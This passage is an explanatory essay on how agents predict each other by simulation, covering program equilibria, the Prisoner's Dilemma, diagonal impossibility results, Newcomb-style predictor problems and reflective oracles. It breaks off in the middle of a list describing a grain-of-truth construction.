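# Simulating an agent that is simulating you: what mutual prediction costs and what it rules out

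## What does it mean to predict an agent by simulating it?

Mutual simulation occurs when two agents each try to predict the other by running a copy of it. A faithful copy does everything the original does, so if the original simulates the other agent, the copy will too, and that simulation may contain another. Game theorists encounter this problem when they study programs that play against each other and can read each other's source code. Decision theorists encounter it in thought experiments about agents that can bargain only by predicting one another. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much computation a prediction takes and whether that computation ever finishes.

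### Two programs that never answer

Two programs, A and B, play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and each receives the other's source code. A's only instruction is to run B, with A's code as input, and play whatever move B plays. B does the same with A. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies game theory at Carnegie Mellon University, called this approach naive but intuitive in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. The intuition is that a player should reward cooperation with cooperation, and the obvious way to find out whether the other program cooperates is to run it.

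When the computer starts A, the calls go as follows.

1. A starts a simulation of B and waits for B's move.
2. The simulated B starts a simulation of A and waits for A's move.
3. The A inside that B starts a simulation of B and waits.
4. The B inside that A starts a simulation of A and waits.

After a thousand calls, a thousand simulations are unfinished and none has returned a move. A simulation could return a move only if one of the programs chose its move without first simulating the other, and neither program has code that does this. A faster machine would reach the deeper levels sooner but still never return a move.

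The two rules do not contradict each other. If both programs cooperated, each would be copying the other correctly, and the same holds if both defected. These two solutions are easy to find on paper, but the procedure cannot reach either. Howard (1988) pointed out the regress in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, while considering how to write a good program for such a tournament. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave it as their reason for looking beyond simulation.

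The regress occurs only if both programs simulate each other. Against a program that always cooperates, A makes one call, gets "cooperate" and cooperates. Copying even works as an incentive if the players submit their programs in turn, as Oesterheld told Filan, because the second player can see that the first program will copy theirs and so does best to submit one that cooperates.

### Agents, copies and depth

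In this setting, an agent is a program, meaning a fixed procedure that takes in information and outputs an action. Howard used programs instead of people to avoid arguments about free will and backwards causation. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) make the idea exact by treating a player's program as a function that takes the texts of all the programs in the game and returns an action. They distinguish a program from its text because many different texts can define the same program.

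Simulating an agent means running its program, or a copy of it, and observing what it does. The copy needs the same input the original would receive. If agent A is simulating agent B, and B will read A's code before acting, then A has to give its own code to the copy of B. If the copy runs that code, A ends up running inside its own simulation of B. Without that input, the simulation still returns a move, but it is the move B would make in some other situation.

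Fidelity is how closely a model's output matches what the real agent would do in the same situation. An exact copy of a deterministic program has perfect fidelity when given the right input. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) treat randomness as an extra input, a sequence of random numbers fed to an otherwise deterministic program, and a simulator may not have access to the sequence its real counterpart will use. Suppose the counterpart cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the simulator runs an exact copy once with fresh random numbers. The copy and the original both cooperate with probability 0.36 and both defect with probability 0.16, so the copy predicts the actual move only 52 per cent of the time. Repeated runs would let the simulator estimate the 60 per cent figure, but each run takes more computation.

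Nesting depth is the number of simulations running one inside another. When program A plays against the unconditional cooperator, the nesting depth is one. If A's counterpart simulates a third, simple program before it moves, the depth is two. When A plays against B, the depth is infinite.

An agent can also predict without simulating, by extrapolating from past behaviour, as entrants did in the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Programs met each other 200 times in the first round, and Howard mentions one entry that tried to recognise its own twin from the opening 56 moves. Extrapolation needs a history, which a single encounter does not supply. An agent that can see its counterpart's source code may instead compare that code with a text it already holds, or search for a proof of what the counterpart will do, without running the counterpart. Simulation takes computation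 to run, but it does not depend on how the counterpart works inside. Cooper and colleagues argue that it remains usable when the counterpart is, say, a large neural network about which nobody can prove much, and that it treats two programs alike if they act alike.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the version Oesterheld gave Filan, each of two players either cooperates, giving the other player 3, or defects, giving itself 1, and each cares only about its own total. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) uses the same payoffs. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first.

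| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here defection is always the best response, since it yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which every choice is a best response to the others. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation, but that isn't an equilibrium because either player could then get 4 by defecting alone.

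A player's minimax value is the payoff it can secure even when all the others try to hold it down. In symbols, for player *i*,

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_i$ is the player's own strategy, $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else and $u_i$ is the player's payoff. The harshest thing a counterpart can do in the table is defect, and the best reply to that earns 1, so the minimax value is 1 for both players.

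### Games played by programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the others and outputs a move for its player, and the payoffs are those of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. Using programs matters because a player who wants to defect must submit a different program, and the other player's program can react to its text.

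The rules must also deal with programs such as A and B that never produce a move. Howard required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Fortnow allows any program, but one that runs forever earns its owner nothing, and each step of computation reduces the payoff of a program that does answer. Under that rule the two copying programs get 0 each, less than if both players had defected. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined when programs fail to halt against each other and consider only those that do halt.

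Several people came up with the idea. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore suggested that game theorists study players who can read each other's Gödel numbers, which encode their programs. In an unpublished 1984 paper, Preston McAfee worked out a program that recognises its own text and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to be printed. His program, MIRROR, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. He imagined a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five unconditional defectors in which every program plays every other once. With the payoffs in the table above (Howard's own were slightly different), each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 3 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors,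 for a total of 17.

In a 1998 book, Ariel Rubinstein discussed machines that read one another's descriptions. The standard formulation and the term "program equilibrium" come from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Tennenholtz observed that two copies of the self-recognising program are in equilibrium, since a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3. He then proved a much more general result, a folk theorem. Game theorists already used that name for results showing that players in repeated games can sustain almost any tolerable outcome by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. Tennenholtz obtained the same range of outcomes in a game played once.

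In his construction for two players, the players agree on a pair of strategies, which may be random, and submit identical programs. The program's text contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player, which is the strategy that holds that player to its minimax value. Each program compares the other's text with its own, then plays its part of the agreement if they match and punishes the other player if they differ. A player who switches alone can then get no more than its minimax value, so it gains nothing by switching as long as the agreement gave it at least that much. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax value, because the player could submit a program that ignores the other program and guarantees that value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program always defects.

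The theorem allows many stable outcomes besides fair cooperation. In Oesterheld's example to Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the table's payoffs, the steady cooperator averages 1.8 and the other player 3.4. The steady cooperator accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 1. Its average payoff is three times the other player's rate of cooperation, so the arrangement holds until that rate falls below one third. The theorem identifies which agreements can be stable, but not which of them the players will reach, or how two authors who have never spoken would come to submit the same text.

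Tennenholtz used a language without loops, which guarantees that every program reaches an action. He noted that a richer language would need a separate rule that each program must reach an action whatever the others submit. Program A breaks that rule, and Fortnow reads the ban on loops as a way to exclude mutual simulation. The founding theorem therefore describes what players can achieve by comparing program texts. It leaves open how much of this they could achieve with programs that run each other. Such programs can be made to stop, for instance by sometimes acting without simulating, as in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*.

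### Agents that cannot read each other

In a program game, every player automatically gets an exact copy of its counterpart. Some real interactions come close to this. Two companies might publish the code of the AI systems that act for them, and Oesterheld remarked to Filan that governments can partly read one another through their laws and constitutions. A declared rule never to negotiate with terrorists works rather like a line of source code. It is also a commitment, a policy that the agent fixes in advance and will not revise when it is time to act. Submitting a program to a program game commits a player in the same way.

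Agents that cannot communicate have much less evidence about each other. They may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or one may live in the other's future. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of such cases, describes agents that must estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists before they can ask what it wants and how it will act.

In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other values, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Neither can check whether the other followed through, or retaliate if it didn't, so the exchange is only as reliable as their predictions.

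In an acausal threat, one agent (the threatener) adopts a policy of harming what another agent (the target) values unless the target does what the threatener wants. The threatener relies on the target to predict this policy, so the threat can influence only a target that models the threatener. The threatener gains from adopting the policy only if it predicts that the target will model the threatener and give in.

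LessWrong's worked example of such a trade assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power has to account for three kinds of work. First, it has to obtain a model of its counterpart. This takes no work if the agent can read the counterpart's code, but it may take the most work of the three if the agent must figure out from first principles who else exists and how they decide. Second, it has to run the model for as many steps as the counterpart would take to decide. Third, if the counterpart decides by modelling others, the agent has to run those models too, and any models inside them. For programs A and B, obtaining the model takes no work and each level adds only one instruction, but the number of levels has no limit.

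## Can two agents fully simulate each other?

Programs A and B never answered because each did nothing but call the other. Giving them more to do does not help. Suppose A runs B until B moves, spends some steps of its own on the result and then moves, while B does the same with A. Write $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the total number of steps each program takes, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the steps each spends on its own work. Then

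$$T_A \ge T_B + w_A \quad \text{and} \quad T_B \ge T_A + w_B.$$

Together these give $T_A \ge T_A + w_A + w_B$, which is false for every finite $T_A$. Suppose each program does 10 steps of its own work, and we guess that B needs 1,000 steps in total. A then needs at least 1,010. But B has to run all of those steps and add its own 10, so it needs at least 1,020, more than we guessed. Starting again from 1,020 gives 1,040, and every further round adds another 20.

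The same reasoning rules out longer circles, in which A runs B, B runs C and C runs A. This budget argument assumes that a simulator takes at least one step for every step it simulates. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs about a million additions, but a formula gives the total in three operations. If A found a similar shortcut through B's code, it could predict B in less time than B takes to move. A would then be predicting B without simulating it, so the budget argument would not apply.

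### A program can contain its own text

Self-reference does not cause the regress, because a program can have its own full text without storing all of it. If A and B each had to store the other's text in full, each text would have to contain a copy of itself, and no finite text has room for that. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that a programmer can always write a program that reconstructs its own text and then computes with it.

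The trick works in English too, as in this instruction: Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The phrase appears once as a command to follow and once as text to copy, and a program can use a block of its own code in the same two ways. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note that the technique also produces two programs that have access to each other's source code.

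So each agent can have the other's full program text. Howard's MIRROR recognises copies of itself and still answers promptly because it compares texts without running them. Executing the text may take much longer, since the number of steps in a run has no fixed relation to the length of the program, and even a ten-line program can run for a year.

### Every predictor gets some program wrong

A second argument covers every kind of predictor, including those that use shortcuts. Let P be any program that reads another program's text and, within $t$ steps, predicts whether that program will play heads or tails. P might simulate, search for proofs or apply rules of thumb. We can now build a contrary program, D, which works as follows.

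1. D reconstructs its own text by Kleene's method.
2. D runs P on that text and waits for the prediction.
3. D plays the other move.

D plays tails if P predicts heads and heads if P predicts tails, so P is wrong about D either way. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because Georg Cantor changed every entry along the diagonal of a table to produce a row that the table did not contain.

D takes only slightly longer to run than P. It contains P's code and runs it at full speed, so its running time is $t$ plus the steps needed to write out its own text and reverse one answer. Suppose, for illustration, that P takes a million steps and D needs 5,000 to write out its text. D then finishes in slightly more than 1,005,000 steps. A predictor allowed two million steps could run D to the end and predict its answer correctly, but that predictor also has a contrary program, which takes slightly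 more than two million steps.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved a general form of this, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. They showed that some yes-or-no problems can be solved within a given time limit but not within a sufficiently smaller one. The proof uses a single program that contradicts every faster program in turn. That program has to interpret whatever text it receives, which is slower than running built-in code, so the gap between the two limits must be larger than the gap between P and D. In the usual model of a computer, it is a little more than a factor of the logarithm of the running time. Extra time therefore increases predictive power, but no finite amount of it makes a predictor right about everyone.

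### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's source code. Suppose also that each predicts the other correctly and plays its best response.

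If the matcher is going to play heads, the mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. The matcher predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the starting assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction with the moves swapped. No consistent outcome exists, so no cleverer procedure could find one. This is a worse problem than A and B had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent outcomes, but the programs could not reach either by running each other.

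If the matcher contains a predictor that takes $t$ steps, a mismatcher with slightly more time can run it, as D did, and win every round by playing the opposite of what it predicts. If the matcher has more time instead, it can win every round by running the mismatcher and copying its move. When two deterministic programs play and both finish, one always loses, either because it predicted wrongly or because it failed to act on its prediction.

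Game theorists saw early on what this meant for their idea of a rational player. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) treated the players who know each other's Gödel numbers as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He argued that even a universal machine, which can run any program, cannot predict its opponents perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game", in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal. The second part of the essay (Binmore 1988) examines what modelling rational players as computing machines involves. In 1990 Luca Anderlini, another economist, proved that no Turing machine makes the correct choice against every opposing machine. In matching pennies, for example, whatever program the matcher submits, some mismatcher runs it and plays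 the opposite.

### Two devices that infer each other

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that a version of this obstacle also applies to agents that predict by means other than computation. The proof starts from the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe and defines an inference device as a pair of functions on that set. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in history $u$, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

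The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?". In symbols, for every $\gamma$ there is an $x$ such that

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big).$$

This standard is generous because a device's answers count even when they are right by accident. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions.

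*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the theorem with two devices, Bob and Alice. Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. If each could infer the other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to its question. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the answers would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

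The proof doesn't involve running time or require self-reference. Wolpert points out that the result would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. He applies it to Laplace's demon, the imagined intellect that could calculate the whole future from a complete description of the present. He concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything about it, because something in that universe would depend on the intellect's own answer.

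The theorem depends on the condition that the devices be distinguishable. Suppose Alice and Bob always receive the same question, either "Will the other answer yes?" or "Will the other answer no?". Both can be right every time if they give the same answer to the first question and opposite answers to the second. Wolpert notes that devices whose setups constrain each other can infer each other. Two agents that know they are copies facing the same problem may be in this position, and the theorem gives no reason to think they must mispredict each other.

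Wolpert also defines a stronger relation that is closer to simulation. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any chosen setup and still answer correctly about the conclusion that follows. It then reproduces the other device's whole range of behaviour, much as a universal Turing machine can run any program on any input. No two devices, distinguishable or not, can strongly infer each other. Strong inference is transitive, so if Alice and Bob strongly inferred each other, Alice would strongly infer herself. She would then be able to guarantee an answer opposite to the one she gives, which is impossible.

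### Simulating a weaker agent

One-way simulation is still possible. Suppose A can run a million steps and B only a thousand. If B decides by a simple rule, A can simulate B's entire decision and still have most of its steps left. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem that, in a set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

Whether A's extra steps help depends on how B decides. If B has no time limit and tries to simulate A, the extra steps only take A through more levels of the regress. If B stops simulating A after a thousand steps and plays a default move, A can simulate B successfully. The stronger agent can therefore simulate the weaker one only if the weaker one doesn't try to simulate it back, or stops trying.

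Even then, B may know a good deal about A. B can reason that A has a large budget and will use it to run B, and this is sometimes enough to work out what A will do. This reasoning may take very few steps, and it can turn A's advantage into a disadvantage.

### Agent simulates predictor

The standard example of that handicap is a version of Newcomb's problem. Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* describes the usual version, in which a predictor places two boxes in front of an agent. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Agents that take only the second box tend to leave with $1,000,000, and agents that take both tend to leave with $1,000.

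Gary Drescher proposed a case in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows only how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, and does not run the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure, and to count every consequence of that output, including its effect on anyone who predicts it. An agent of this kind would normally take one box, but this one can simulate the predictor.

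1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what it has predicted.
2. The agent now regards the contents of the boxes as settled, whatever it does, so it takes both for an extra $1,000.
3. The predictor, which knows that the agent is able to simulate it, has foreseen steps 1 and 2 and left the large box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor would have treated the prediction as depending on its choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

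The agent's simulation correctly showed that the predictor expected it to take both boxes, and the predictor's expectation was also correct. This is mutual prediction without mutual simulation, because the agent ran the predictor while the predictor reasoned about the agent at a high level. The diagonal argument permits this. It rules out a predictor that is right about every program, but two programs can still be right about each other. The agent in Newcomb's problem also has no incentive to make the prediction false, unlike the mismatcher in matching pennies.

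Vladimir Slepnev turned the example into a formal model in 2011. A later model, in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, helps show what goes wrong. Both sides decide by searching for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest conceivable payoff, $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

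In the first case, the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some maximum length, while the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit. The agent cannot run the predictor's search to the end, but it can prove that the predictor's conclusion about it will be correct, and hence that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It takes one box and gets the money.

If the searches are swapped, the agent's search has no limit but uses only the weaker axioms. The agent can check each step of the predictor's limited search, so it can prove what is in the boxes. But it cannot prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are reliable, so it never connects the contents of the boxes with its own choice. If the million-dollar box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case.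 The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves the million-dollar box empty.

The extra computing power harms the agent here only because it lets the agent learn the prediction before it has any reason to think that the prediction depends on its decision. A commenter on the post argued that such an agent may even be right to take both boxes, since it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. Others have questioned whether the problem is a fair test, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a post with that question as its title. But the predictor does not penalise computing power itself, since an equally powerful agent that was known to take one box would find the million dollars in it.

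One remedy is for the agent to commit to taking one box before it finishes the simulation. Drescher, in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, raised a harder variant against one such algorithm, in which the agent must output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. The algorithm would have to prove its simulation correct before it could prove that any action was worth more than nothing, and by then it would already know the prediction. The algorithm's defender replied that it would need a modification, but did not find this alarming because the algorithm was meant only as a minimal solution. An agent could still adopt a policy of taking one box whatever its simulation shows, but it would have to do so before it started calculating which action paid most.

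Slepnev also described a two-player game, recounted in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, in which simulation puts the simulator at a disadvantage for the same reason. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. Its best response is 6 if the human will write 4, and 1 if the human will write 9. A human who is confident that the agent will simulate them and give its best response therefore does well to write 9, and needs no great computing power to work this out. If the agent were known to write 5 regardless of what it found, the human could do no better than to write 5.

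### Partial, random and approximate prediction

The impossibility arguments concern predictors that must always give a definite move. A predictor that may decline to answer can avoid error. For example, it could run a deterministic counterpart for a thousand steps, report the move if one appears and otherwise report nothing. D would be one of the programs for which it reported nothing. An agent can also model its counterpart to a limited depth and guess the rest. In both cases the agent still needs some way to act when the model reaches its limit.

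Randomness weakens both arguments. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin cannot be exploited, even by an opponent who knows its program. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players do this. Similarly, a predictor that reports probabilities can be right about a program designed to contradict it, if the correct report is one half. Fallenstein and colleagues base their reflective oracles on this observation. These are hypothetical devices that answer some questions at random. Randomness also weakens the budget argument because a copy of B with fresh random numbers may stop much sooner than B itself, so A can sometimes run a complete copy of B in fewer steps than the real B takes.

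How accurately two players can predict each other depends on whether they want each other to predict well. If each player in matching pennies acts on its prediction of the other, exactly one of them is right in every round, so when the matcher is right 70 per cent of the time, the mismatcher is right only 30 per cent. But two drivers deciding which side of the road to use can both be right every time.

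Players in a repeated game can learn from each other's past moves, but this does not always make them able to predict each other. Nachbar (1996) identified a possible conflict between predicting an opponent and playing optimally against it. Foster and Young, in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, went further for players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They found games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the action reveals information, and the opponent may respond by doing something else. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe such results as part of a long-standing problem of giving players consistent beliefs about one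 another. They use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that avoids this problem.

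## Would unlimited computing power remove the problem?

More speed would not help programs A and B, because their regress has no last level. A computer that could complete infinitely many steps would help more, because it could run every step of a program that never stops and then report that it had not stopped. Computer scientists call an idealised device with this ability a halting oracle. It correctly determines whether any ordinary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

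An agent with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program. It asks the oracle whether the program finishes, runs the program if it does, and otherwise knows that no move will come. But the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs, so it can't help with a counterpart that also has a halting oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues note that one such machine cannot in general predict another. The diagonal argument still applies, because a program built to do the opposite of what is predicted can consult the oracle too. A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the halting oracle, but not about machines that use the stronger oracle itself, so two equally powerful agents would still be unable in general to predict each other.

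### An oracle for programs that consult it

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and it always finishes with an output of 0 or 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle O is reflective if, for every such question,

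$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. Each call is independent, so repeating a question can produce a different answer.

Random answers keep the oracle consistent even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make $1-q$ equal to 0. If $1-q$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make $1-q$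 equal to 1. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, so the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle has not made a false statement about it.

An agent can still learn a probability to any desired accuracy. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle answers yes for $p = 0.5$, no for 0.75 and yes for 0.625, so the probability lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Ten questions narrow the range until it is about 0.001 wide. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this procedure never runs M. It predicts M's output from M's description alone.

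The oracle also lets A and B finish. Suppose each makes a single call to the oracle, asking whether the other cooperates with probability above one half, and cooperates if the answer is yes. Three outcomes are consistent with the definition above: both cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability one half. Which one occurs depends on the oracle, because many different oracles are reflective.

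Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle exists. Their proof relies on a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash had used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. They also extended the definition to programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any way, so it may treat the probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

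### Matching pennies with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Write $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ for the agent's expected payoffs from each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent contains a comparison program E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

The program E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E's probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then takes the action the oracle returns. E must predict the counterpart's action, so it contains the counterpart's program. That program also consists of a single call to the oracle, so E always finishes.

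Let heads be action 1 and let a win be worth 1. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability $m$ and the mismatcher plays heads with probability $n$. The matcher wins with probability $n$ if it plays heads and $1-n$ if it plays tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability $(n - (1-n) + 1)/2 = n$. The same calculation for the mismatcher gives $1-m$.

1. If $n$ is above one half, the oracle tells the matcher to play heads every time, so $m = 1$. The mismatcher's comparison program then never outputs 1, so the mismatcher always plays tails and $n = 0$, a contradiction.
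2. If $n$ is below one half, the matcher always plays tails, so $m = 0$. The mismatcher then always plays heads and $n = 1$, another contradiction.
3. So $n$ is exactly one half. If $m$ were anything other than one half, the mismatcher would always make the same move and $n$ would be 0 or 1. So $m$ is one half too.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player asks the oracle which action is better and takes the action it names. Because the two actions are equally good, the oracle answers at random, so the randomness comes from the oracle rather than the players.

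The general theorem covers any number of players. Agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their comparison programs. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also results from some reflective oracle. For two drivers choosing a side of the road, one oracle puts both on the left and another puts both on the right. The drivers coordinate because they consult the same oracle, but the theory does not explain how they came to share it.

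The equilibrium may also be a poor one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. When payoffs are scaled to between 0 and 1, this difference becomes a quarter, so a comparison program that outputs 1 to favour cooperation has a 3/8 probability of doing so. Because this is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no, and both agents defect. They predict each other perfectly but get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects and treats the counterpart's move as independent of it.

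### The grain of truth problem

The agents so far know each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which players start out uncertain about each other's strategies and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if every player acts optimally on its beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a measure of how well it fits the evidence, so a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero however well it fits.

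The condition is hard to meet, even though the probability can be tiny. The other players are also acting optimally on their beliefs, so each player's hypotheses must include optimal responses to hypotheses like its own. Kalai and Lehrer give an example that works, using a set of strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who becomes confident that the other will first defect in round 50 does best to defect from round 49, and this plan is also in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, an optimal response may lie outside it.

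Simply adding the missing strategy doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting loop. If we add player 1's best strategy to the set that player 2 considers possible, player 2's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change too. Adding that new strategy to player 1's set may then change player 1's best strategy, and so on.

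The set of all computable strategies is not large enough either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, weighs every computable environment and acts optimally on the result, but AIXI itself is not computable. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the worlds the first one considers. The set of all strategies, computable or not, is too large for any prior to give every member a positive probability.

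### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar's theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, applies to repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the rest and a player gains by seeing the opponent's move first. No set of strategies for such a game can meet all four of these conditions.

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
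- Purity: for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

Strategies that use a reflective oracle meet every condition except purity. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that purity fails. They list all the programs that can consult the oracle and define a strategy that, in round $t$, asks the oracle about the $t$-th program and makes the move that program is less likely to make. Every deterministic strategy in the set is some program on the list, say the 40th, so its move in round 40 differs from the defined strategy's. No deterministic strategy in the set can therefore replace the defined strategy for the whole game.

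Dean Foster and Peyton Young's result uses small random changes to the payoffs, such as shifting each payoff in matching pennies by a tiny amount drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and after the shift the chance of an exact tie is zero. So both players make definite moves. Like any two deterministic players of this game, they must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

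This argument doesn't apply to reflective oracles for two reasons. The set of games and strategies that Wyeth and colleagues consider can be written out as a list, which rules out payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. Players also give some weight to programs that never finish, and the oracle determines how those programs count. It can set their probabilities so that heads and tails come out exactly equal. This is mathematically sound, but it relies on the oracle to create the tie. The argument still holds for players whose payoffs vary in the way Foster and Young describe.

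### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues were the first to claim a general solution. Their construction has four steps.

1. List every program that can toss coins and consult a given reflective oracle.
2. Where a program might never produce an output, let the oracle assign the missing probability, so that every program on the list defines complete behaviour.
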